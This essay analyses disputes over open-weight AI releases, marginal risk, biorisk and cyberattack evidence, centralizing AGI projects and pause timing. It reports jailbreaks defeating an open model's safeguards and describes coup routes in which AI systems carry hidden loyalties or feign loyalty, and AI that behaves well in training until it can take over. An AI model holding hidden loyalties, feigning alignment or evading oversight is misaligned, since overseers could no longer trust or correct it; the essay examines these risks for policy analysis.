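Both sides accept that nobody can recall published weights, whereas a company that wrongly withholds a model can publish it the next year. This asymmetry is a fact about the technology, but how much caution it justifies depends on a forecast of how much harm the delay would do.

Users can also remove a model's safeguards, a factual claim that testers have largely confirmed. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open models with every safeguard deliberately removed. Hundreds of them are versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose release the company had delayed for extra safety testing. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or dangerous biology tasks, according to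 The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

The claim that attackers would gain from this is a forecast. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, the next Z.ai model, released in August. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. GLM-5.3 can also build a cyberattack from start to finish on its own. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release "significantly" increases what malicious actors can do, and add that defenders can benefit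 too. Whether the increase is big enough to count as significant depends on how that word is defined.

Withholding a model mainly delays wide access to its abilities, because open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About four months after its announcement, GLM-5.3 gave everyone similar abilities. Judging how much a few months' delay helps requires another forecast, and the answer probably differs between fields. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time, but in Amodei's pandemic example a defense takes years.

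### The case for openness

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in *Media Monitor*, says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Her argument combines a value judgment, that concentrated power is very bad, with a forecast, that open models make it less likely.

*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a December essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, makes a more specific forecast. Its summary calls open weights the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism. Amodei also fears authoritarian governments, but in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) he calls it "irrelevant" whether their models have open weights, because he worries that such a government might build more powerful models than the United States has. The two sides share a fear, but one forecasts what citizens can do with AI and the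 other forecasts what governments can do with it, so both could be right.

Some arguments make several kinds of claim in a few words. The guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) warns that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls because of "speculative risks" could create "a new form of digital feudalism". It forecasts that paywalls would leave most people dependent on a few companies, and the word "feudalism" adds a judgment of how bad that would be. Calling the risks speculative is partly a comment on the evidence and partly a view about who has to prove their case before anyone restricts a technology.

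Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, independent researchers could study the safety of a model close to the frontier without needing the developer's permission. Forecasters who expect this research to make AI systems easier to control should enter a reduction in the risk of takeover, while those who expect freely available models to help AI systems escape control should enter an increase.

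Amodei and Masnick's dispute is at least partly about the word "ban". Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open models, but he does want controls on chip exports, action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of another) and mandatory safety testing (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight AI models*). Masnick replies in his headline that Anthropic just wants to ban everything that makes open models good. Chalmers's method would be to drop the word and ask what should happen to an open model that fails the mandatory test because anyone can strip out its safeguards. If Amodei would stop its release and Masnick would allow it, they disagree about the policy itself.

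### Marginal risk

Much of the dispute over forecasts is about marginal risk, the harm a release would add beyond what people can already do with closed models, older open models and the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes the steps: an assessor describes the threat, estimates the existing risk and defenses without open models, gives evidence of the risk the weights would add, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to say how large the marginal risk was for threats such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. They also found that earlier studies disagreed partly because they had covered different steps and made different assumptions.

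The result depends heavily on the baseline, the situation that the assessor compares the release with. Suppose the risk of a misuse catastrophe by 2050 would be 5 percent after a company releases its model, and that release would lower the risk of concentration by half a point compared with withholding it. Ana and Ben agree on this and give both outcomes a weight of 10. All the numbers are invented:

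| Baseline for misuse | Risk under the baseline | Misuse risk attributed to release | Value of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet only | 3% | +2 | −15 |
| The internet and closed models | 4% | +1 | −5 |
| The internet, closed models and existing open models | 4.8% | +0.2 | +3 |

If Ana uses the first row and Ben the last, they reach opposite verdicts even though they share the same values and beliefs about the world. Only the last row fits the company's question, because existing models will still be available if it withholds its own. The other rows attribute to the new model harm that earlier ones made possible. They also mix baselines, because the half point of benefit is measured against withholding.

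*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed safety policies and found that developers don't apply one baseline consistently. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing alternatives. OpenAI did make such a comparison for gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2026) trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. The resulting model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and at most slightly better in biology than other open models, so they judged that releasing gpt-oss would add little harm.

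Similar results look more worrying against an older baseline. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. As a free model with nearly expert knowledge, gpt-oss would look like a big change to someone comparing it with the internet alone, but hardly any change to someone comparing it with DeepSeek's R1, which did about as well.

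Using the newest baseline can let risk accumulate unchecked. If ten releases in a row each add 0.2 points of risk, they add two points in total, but a rule that approves every small increase would approve them all. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls this a "boiling frog" effect. Counting benefits as well as harms helps, because a release that does slightly more harm than good then gets a negative value, however small the harm.

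A harder case arises when two companies are about to publish equally capable models. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds almost no harm or benefit, because the other model will be available anyway. But a law that binds both could prevent all the harm and benefit the two releases would add together. Assessing the law therefore requires a different baseline from assessing either release.

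The effect of an American law also depends on China. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for security and controllability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the Chinese government hasn't yet decided how to balance these goals. If Chinese companies keep publishing models as good as the American ones, an American restriction would do little to stop attackers. It might also leave people who want open models dependent on Chinese suppliers.

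### Evidence on biological attacks

The most direct forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. It asked how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028, and how the answer would change under various conditions. These are the experts' median answers:

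| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row required all frontier models to have closed weights, but they also included measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). The screening covered both customers and orders at companies that make DNA and similar molecules. The drop of 0.85 points is the effect of all these measures together, so it doesn't show how much closed weights alone would contribute, let alone what one company would achieve by withholding one model's weights while others publish theirs.

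The conditional forecasts may also be poor predictions. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If the experts' conditional forecast were reliable, estimates made since then should be near 1.5 percent. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that a later survey by the institute found a median of 0.3 percent for a similar outbreak. The two surveys had different panels, so this comparison is rough. Perhaps people find a test result more alarming when they imagine it than after it has happened.

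That later survey accompanied an experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. They had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond the goals and safety training.

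Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent) and got further through most of the steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that even if AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

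The trial used closed models with safety classifiers switched off, so they are a reasonable stand-in for equally capable open models without safeguards. It compared them with the internet alone. If all those models together gave beginners only modest help, one more open model of similar ability would probably have given them very little. The result is much weaker evidence about trained biologists or the far more capable models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. On computer-based biology tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI could bring people with limited training up to expert level or beyond, which suggests that the difficulty in the trial was in the hands-on work.

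Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the trial's results. Their median predictions were that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group would finish. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the real figures, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak in 2028 and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Their forecasts also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's answers as well as the results, so the trial may not be the only cause. When asked to imagine a new trial in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the forecasters gave a median risk of 0.7 percent. Repeating the trial with current models could therefore move the forecasts again, in either direction.

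### Evidence from cyberattacks

Cyberattack incidents can be studied, although they are hard to interpret. Blanco reports that on October 6, 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release, and that he took this as weakening the case for prohibiting open models. But attackers rarely announce which model they used, so the lack of public cases was weak evidence that there were no such attacks. In early November, British officials still hadn't seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly found vulnerabilities (Martin 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

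Three weeks later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), Martin quotes the agency as saying that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell illicit access to models that run on a company's servers. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

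This is good evidence that attackers use open models and find them useful. But the NCSC also names resold access as a source of AI, and some attackers would switch to it if open models disappeared. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3 in August, but timing alone can't distinguish that model's effect from the effects of older models or the hacking software. To estimate what one more release would add, researchers would need to know which models attackers used, what they would have used otherwise and how many attacks would then have failed. Even then, they couldn't infer from these incidents alone how much a release would add to the risk of an attack that kills a million people.

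### The missing forecast of concentration

Supporters of openness also need to forecast by how many percentage points open weights reduce the risk that a small group gains lasting control. None of the arguments for openness described here includes such a forecast. Kapoor and colleagues list the distribution of decision-making power among the benefits of open models, but they call the benefits theoretical and ask for research to test them. Researchers can't run a trial to see whether open weights prevent dictatorship, but they could measure some of the steps by which open weights might do so, such as how much market share open models take from the largest companies, or how often dissidents use open models to get around censorship.

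Without an estimate, we can still calculate how large the benefit of open weights would have to be. In the institute's scenario where half of non-experts can make influenza, the package of safeguards lowered epidemic risk by 0.85 percentage points in one year. Assume, generously, that closed weights accounted for all of that reduction. If lasting tyranny would be ten times as bad as such an epidemic, open weights would match that benefit by lowering the risk of tyranny by 0.085 points in the same year. If tyranny would be a hundred times as bad, a reduction of 0.0085 points, less than one chance in 10,000, would be enough.

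This shows that, for people who consider tyranny much worse than an epidemic, effects far too small to measure could decide whether open weights are worth the risk. It doesn't show that they are worth it, since open weights might do nothing against tyranny or even help a would-be tyrant. People with this view have the most reason to want better evidence about concentrated control, which would help them more than another trial of laboratory skills.

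### Which disagreements would survive agreed forecasts

Nobody in this dispute has published a full set of value weights and forecasts, so a swap test isn't possible, and any diagnosis has to rely on what people have said. Fasano and colleagues' disagreement with Lambert over GLM-5.3 looks like one about forecasts. Nothing suggests that they differ over how bad a major cyberattack would be, so their disagreement should end if they agreed on how much the model helps attackers and defenders.

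Amodei and the *Journal of Democracy* essay also share an important value, opposition to authoritarian rule. Their positions would probably be closer if they agreed on how much open models help dissidents and attackers. The disagreement between Amodei and Masnick needs to be restated before anyone can say what it is about. Amodei and the signatories of the industry letter have little left to settle about models without dangerous capabilities, since he calls such models a public good.

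If both sides agreed on a probability, they could no longer argue about whether the "speculative" risks were proven enough to count, but part of the dispute would remain. One side might still want to guard against the worst case even when the expected benefits of release were larger, and no forecast can change that attitude to risk. Another argument in the industry letter, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026), is that open models give users more control. People who want that control only because it prevents abuses could change their minds about release if the forecasts were unfavorable, but people who think everyone has a right to run and modify their own software might not.

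Seger's argument is the most likely to leave people disagreeing about values, because it depends on how bad concentrated power is compared with the harm attackers could do. Like Ana and Ben in the first example, people could agree on how much open weights change both risks and still want opposite policies.

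## Centralization: rival projects against concentrated power

Unlike open weights, centralization would gather control over AI in one place. Hadshar and Davidson examine whether a single Western project would lower the risk of AI takeover enough to justify the power it would hold.

Hadshar and Davidson use "centralizing" to mean either merging all the Western AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one. In the online discussion of their note, a reader objected that regulation strict enough to stop a race, with one body deciding who may train which models, should also count as centralization. Davidson replied that he meant a single project doing all the pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. He and the reader could agree that strict regulation is a good idea and still give opposite answers to "Should we centralize AI?"

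Even the narrow definition covers very different policies. A single project could be an unchecked monopoly close to the president, or an accountable body that has to share its technology. Several projects could face careless or good regulation. Hadshar and Davidson think these differences matter more than the number of projects, so anyone forecasting the effect of "centralization" is partly guessing which version would happen.

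### What a merger would change

Hadshar and Davidson consider three effects and list open questions about each:

| | Likely effect of a merger | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Less between Western developers, unclear with China | Does competition also improve safety? Could regulation restrain several developers? Would pooled computing power speed up the US more than other changes slowed it? How much would China speed up? How much better would security be? |
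| Concentration of power | More | How well would market rules and checks on the project work? How much would power concentrate anyway? |
| Security of model weights | Unclear | How big would the project be? How well could several projects protect themselves? Would a single project attract more serious attacks? |

Rival projects may neglect safety to get ahead, but they also have reasons to examine one another's systems, publish safety research and attract customers who want reliable products. The effect of centralization on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power could lengthen the American lead, and a longer lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might centralize in response, bureaucracy might slow the American project, and a project set up to beat China would be politically hard to pause.

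One reader thought a merger would slow progress massively and cited fusion research as an example. According to this reader, supporters of one reactor design won most of the government money for half a century and crowded out better ideas. Another reader thought fusion was slow because it needed better materials and electronics. Even if the two agreed that a merger would slow AI down, they might disagree about whether that was good. Hadshar and Davidson had listed delay as a drawback because it would shrink the lead over China, while supporters of a slower pace count it as a benefit because it gives safety researchers more time. Davidson called the second view reasonable but doubted that bureaucracy was a good way to gain time, since it also makes a project less competent.

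A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help with security, but it would be a more tempting target. One reader gave a rough calculation in which spies have a 50 percent chance of stealing the weights from one merged project, but only a 33 percent chance against each of three smaller ones, because they have to divide their effort. If the three attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.67^3$, or about 70 percent. Another reader argued that several projects would be only as secure as the weakest of them. One of the authors replied that security only has to be good enough, and that the US government could probably protect two to five projects to a high standard. The first reader's calculation doesn't test that claim, because it assumes the success rates.

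### How a few people could seize power

Hadshar and Davidson are surest about the concentration of power, though they don't know how large this effect would be. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how this concentration could end in a seizure of power. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. Advanced AI could do these people's jobs, which opens three routes to a coup.

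The first risk is that military robots are openly loyal to a leader. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that the robots obey presidential orders, and the designers might never decide what the robots should do if an order is illegal. Coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions when nobody stopped them.

Secret loyalty is another route. The head of an AI company could replace human researchers with obedient AI systems and order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors. Armed forces might then buy systems that pass every test and later turn on the government.

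In the third, a few people keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack an army's machines.

A merger would make the last two routes easier. Outside auditors would know much less than the project about how to hide or detect loyalties, and the project's own audits might rely on AI systems that were already disloyal. No other developer would have equally capable systems to keep watch, and no competitor would give the project a reason to sell its best models. Forethought therefore recommends avoiding a merger unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

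These mechanisms are plausible and supported by early experiments in which researchers trained models to hide their aims. But Forethought doesn't estimate how many percentage points a merger would add to the risk of a coup, and the routes depend on AI much more capable than what existed when it published the report.

### Does the verdict depend on a low risk of AI takeover?

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose centralization because they forecast that it would greatly concentrate power without much reducing the risk of AI takeover. They expect little reduction because China would speed up and regulation could limit the harm from Western racing. They put the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which is lower than many people's estimates.

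A reader argued in the discussion that their conclusion depends entirely on that low number, because if AI systems are likely to take over, which humans were in charge beforehand matters little. The reader would also prefer rule by almost any human group to humanity losing control, which is a claim about how bad the two outcomes are. The authors replied that a merger might not help even if the risk of takeover were much higher, since it could make the race with China worse. They added that it isn't obvious whether a human dictatorship would be better than an AI one, and that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

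Another reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some disastrous ones, so more projects mean more draws. Suppose each project independently has a 5 percent chance of building a system that would try to take over. With five projects, the chance of at least one such system is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23 percent. Five projects are therefore much more dangerous than one if a single bad system can cause a catastrophe. But if a single good system can prevent it, all five would have to be bad, and the chance of that is less than one in a million.

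The argument depends on whether attack is easier than defense. The reader thought it was, because people are easy to kill and to threaten. Davidson thought that for the next few years, one responsible developer could do more good than a careless one could do harm. The responsible developer might, for example, find a way to make AI safe and share it, or prove to everyone that ordinary training produces dangerous systems. He expected this to reverse eventually, perhaps when AI could design world-ending weapons. The reader doubted that companies would share valuable secrets with competitors.

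Davidson later became more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but he also thought two were probably better than six. Someone with that view would favor merging six projects into two but oppose merging the last two, so asking whether they favor "more centralization" won't reveal much.

### Would human rulers be worse than AI rulers?

A merger that lowers the risk of AI takeover but raises the risk of human tyranny is worthwhile only if AI takeover is bad enough compared with human tyranny. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, first posted in January 2025, Davidson disputes the common assumption that it is.

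Davidson first compares the average AI system with the average person. Evolution sometimes favored selfishness and cruelty in our ancestors, and people still often gain from behaving badly. But developers train AI systems to be helpful, honest and harmless, and can monitor them far more closely than a society can monitor its members. He therefore expects future AI systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

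But neither an average AI system nor an average person is likely to seize the world, so the comparison has to be between the AI systems and the people that would. This makes AI takeover look worse, since it would mean that training had failed in some way. We also know less about the values of future AI than about human values, so the worst cases could be very bad.

How much worse depends on what leads an AI system to seize power. Davidson thinks the main cause would be a failure to make it accept human control, which is partly separate from whether it wants good things for the world. Human usurpers, on the other hand, are likely to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters:

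| | Share with good values | Chance of seizing power, good values | Chance of seizing power, bad values | Share of takeovers by those with good values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, if bad values are the main cause | 80% | 5% | 60% | 25% |
| AI, if rejecting human control is the main cause | 80% | 10% | 15% | 73% |
| Human leaders | 70% | 1% | 20% | 10% |

In the first row, 80 percent of AI systems are good and 20 percent are bad. Five percent of the good systems and 60 percent of the bad ones seize power, which is 4 percent and 12 percent of all systems, so good systems carry out a quarter of the takeovers. In the second row they carry out almost three quarters, although just as many AI systems have good values.

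Davidson leans toward thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. He adds that humans are more likely than AI to be sadistic or vengeful, and more likely to make disastrous mistakes, although a ruler who took an AI system's advice could avoid such mistakes. But he also notes that a completely secure ruler has less to gain from mistreating people, and that developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness, which could produce systems that fill the future with things of little value to us.

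Most of these premises are forecasts about what training rewards, which people or systems would seize power, and how they would rule. The others are the value judgments that human moral standards are the right measure and that deliberate cruelty can be about as bad as an empty or wasted future. So when two people give different weights to AI takeover and human tyranny, much of the difference may come from unstated forecasts.

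Most objections in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* are to its forecasts. Several commenters argued that nice behavior is poor evidence of nice values, because a capable system with any long-term goal would behave well in training until it had a chance to take over. Others noted that AI systems often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. One system meant to recognize tumors learned to recognize rulers, presumably because rulers appeared in the photographs of tumors. One commenter thought Davidson was right if making AI safe is easy and wrong if it is hard, and expected newer training methods to make it hard.

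Some commenters also argued that AI rulers would be much more likely than human ones to cause human extinction. Even a tyrant usually wants other people around to love or fear him, and as long as people exist, they may one day be free. Others countered that a human ruler with powerful AI might live indefinitely, need nobody, and prefer artificial companions.

One objection depends more on values. A dictator's cruelty might mainly affect the people nearby while distant parts of the universe did well, but an AI system with strange goals might convert the whole universe into something worthless. Someone who cares about the total amount of good in the universe will give this difference a lot of weight, but someone who cares mainly about people alive today, or about preventing extreme suffering, may not.

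Another commenter pointed out that people deciding whether to work on AI safety should consider the takeovers their work might prevent, rather than the average takeover. Their work matters in worlds where it barely succeeds or barely fails, and an AI system that was almost safe may keep some human values. Similarly, when judging a merger, the weight given to AI takeover should reflect the takeovers the merger would prevent, and the weight given to power concentration should reflect the people it would put in charge, who may be elected officials rather than random usurpers.

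### The break-even ratio

If a merger lowers the risk of AI takeover by $r$ percentage points and raises the risk of power concentration by $c$ points, its value is

$$V = r\,w_{\text{takeover}} - c\,w_{\text{conc}}.$$

It is positive only if the risk it removes, times its weight, exceeds the risk it adds, times its weight. When $r$ is positive, that means

$$\frac{w_{\text{takeover}}}{w_{\text{conc}}} > \frac{c}{r}.$$

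The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. If a merger removes two percentage points of takeover risk and adds four of concentration risk, it does more good than harm only by the values of people who think AI takeover is more than twice as bad as power concentration.

In their swap test, Ana and Ben both gave AI takeover a weight of 100, but Ana gave power concentration 30 and Ben gave it 80. Ana therefore considers takeover 3.3 times as bad as concentration, and Ben considers it 1.25 times as bad. With the forecasts above, the merger is worth 200 − 120 = +80 to Ana and 200 − 320 = −120 to Ben. They share these forecasts, so they disagree only about values. Someone who accepts Davidson's conclusion considers takeover less bad than concentration and would also oppose this merger.

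In the next example, forecasts decide. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that a merger would cut the risk of AI takeover by a tenth, and would raise the chance of power concentration from 10 to 20 percent in futures without an AI takeover. But one of them thinks that takeover is unlikely and the other expects it:

| Takeover risk without a merger | Takeover risk with a merger | Change in concentration | Break-even ratio | Value with Ana's weights | Value with Ben's weights |
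|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | +9.2 | 9.2 | −176 | −636 |
| 80% | 72% | +3.6 | 0.45 | +692 | +512 |

In the first row, the risk of concentration rises from 9 percent (10 percent of 90) to 18.2 percent (20 percent of 91). In the second, it rises only from 2 to 5.6 percent, because humans hold power in few of the remaining futures. Ana's and Ben's ratios both lie between 0.45 and 9.2, so in each row their weights give the same sign. Either of them will oppose the merger if they think takeover is unlikely and support it if they expect takeover.

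This example puts the reader's objection to Hadshar and Davidson in numbers and shows that the level of risk can matter a great deal. But the result depends on the assumption that a merger lowers the risk of takeover. If the merger provoked China and raised that risk from 80 to 84 percent, the risk of concentration would still rise from 2 to 3.2 percent, and the merger would be bad however the two risks were weighted. Hadshar and Davidson made this reply, and the reader would need evidence about China to answer it.

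The formula leaves out misuse. If better security also kept weights away from terrorists, that benefit would go on the same side as $r$, and a merger could be worthwhile at a lower ratio.

It also requires a rule for coups that go wrong. Forethought points out that someone might seize power with the help of AI systems that only pretend to be loyal and later take control themselves. Under Ana and Ben's definitions, this counts as an AI takeover, although it began as a human one. A merger that makes coups easier could therefore also raise the risk of AI takeover, which would reduce $r$ and might make it negative.

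### Designs and recent proposals

Much of the work on centralization is aimed at reducing $c$ through a safer project design. Forethought recommends that the project be a partnership with private companies rather than nationalized, that legislators, courts and ideally allied countries oversee it, and that several companies sell access to its models. Davidson suggested in the online discussion that the project do only pre-training and safety tests, and leave more than five companies to adapt and sell the results. Such rules would help only if they lasted. A project that already held enormous power might be able to drop them, whereas competition limits a company whether or not its leaders like it.

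An international project would spread control among governments. Forethought's work compares projects led by the United Nations, a single government, private companies and a coalition of countries. One model is Intelsat, the international consortium set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Following it would mean treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon. A project that included China could also end the race that a Western merger might intensify. Hadshar and Davidson think the case for a merger that includes China is probably stronger than the case for an American one, since American regulators can restrain American companies but not Chinese ones. They also think the United States and China are very unlikely to agree to it.

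Several recent arguments for and against government control do not address a merger. In Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze writes that the White House has compared its Genesis Mission for AI to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He finds the comparison unhelpful, partly because AI developed in private companies. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also warns that nuclear analogies are misguiding AI policy.

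A government can also gain power over AI while the companies remain separate. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) describes how the US government caused two of the country's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June. If officials can already do that, a merger might add less to their power than Hadshar and Davidson assumed in 2024. But the merger might also be more dangerous than they assumed if it removed the last companies able to resist.

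People who distrust concentrated power disagree about public ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, repeats his call to nationalize the AI companies and rules out a bailout for the "oligarchs" who own them. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or government ownership, and that the United States should reject them. Ackerman's proposal could put all the companies under one owner without combining their research, so Hadshar and Davidson's argument about losing competitors only partly applies to it.

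### What the parties disagree about

Hadshar and Davidson share most of their critics' fears. Their dispute with the reader who expects AI takeover is mainly over forecasts of how likely a takeover is and whether a merger would make it less likely. The second forecast deserves more attention, because even a large risk can't justify a merger that wouldn't reduce it. Evidence about how China responds to American policy and whether regulation restrains companies would bear directly on that forecast.

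Ackerman and Thierer seem to differ partly over whom to fear. Someone who expects company owners to abuse AI will see public ownership as a way to spread power, while someone who expects officials to abuse it will see public ownership as a way to concentrate it. A fair comparison would require both of them to estimate how likely a small group is to gain lasting control under public ownership and under private ownership. They may also disagree about property rights and the proper role of government, and a forecast of a coup would not settle those disagreements.

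The disagreement over human and AI rulers is the most likely to persist even if people come to agree on the forecasts. Better knowledge of how training shapes an AI system's goals could bring Davidson and his critics much closer. But people who agreed on exactly what each kind of ruler would do could still disagree about whether a cruel human empire is worse than a universe with no people in it.

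## Pauses: when the same risk estimate supports opposite policies

Two people can accept Irving's estimate of a roughly 50 percent chance of extinction from AI and still disagree about a pause, because they disagree about whose lives count or how much people would gain if all went well.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people who are alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves for later work the impersonal view, which also counts people who might come to exist. Bostrom thinks developing AI is more like risky surgery for a patient with heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. About 170,000 people die every day, so going without superintelligence isn't safe either.

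### The break-even risk

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it cured aging and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent of people would die each year, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Suppose the choice is between launching it now and never launching it, and a launch kills everyone at once with probability $x$. Launching raises life expectancy if

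$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \qquad \text{or} \qquad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%.$$

If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because aging turned out to be hard to cure, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

Irving's 50 percent lies between these two thresholds. At that risk, launching raises life expectancy from 40 years to 700 if success means 1,400 years of life, but lowers it to 30 if success means 60. So even people who share the risk estimate and the person-affecting view can disagree about launching if their forecasts of what medicine could achieve differ. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the 33 percent threshold would rise to 67 percent.

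The calculation also assumes that only the average matters, which is a value judgment. Bostrom notes that $x$ can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Under the 97 percent threshold, a launch would therefore also be acceptable if it were certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. Many people who care only about those alive today would reject such a launch.

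### How long to wait

A more realistic choice is when to launch, since safety research could lower the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a yearly rate $m_0 = 1/40$ before the launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ after a successful one. The risk of a fatal launch starts at $p_0$ and shrinks by a constant fraction each year. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk per year, the continuous rate is $r = -\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$. Life expectancy with a launch at time $t$ is then

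$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best time to launch is

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1},$$

or immediately if this is negative. The formula gives these waiting times in years:

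| Risk if launched now | Safety work removes 1% of the risk per year | 10% per year | 50% per year | 90% per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

If the starting risk is 50 percent and safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10 percent a year, the first year of work removes about five percentage points of risk. During that year 2.5 percent of people die, but the launch would have killed half of them anyway, so the loss is only about 1.25 points, and waiting is clearly better. After 9.4 years the risk is down to 19 percent, and another year of work removes only about two points, which no longer outweighs the loss from waiting. If progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. The longest waits come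 from high starting risks and fairly slow progress.

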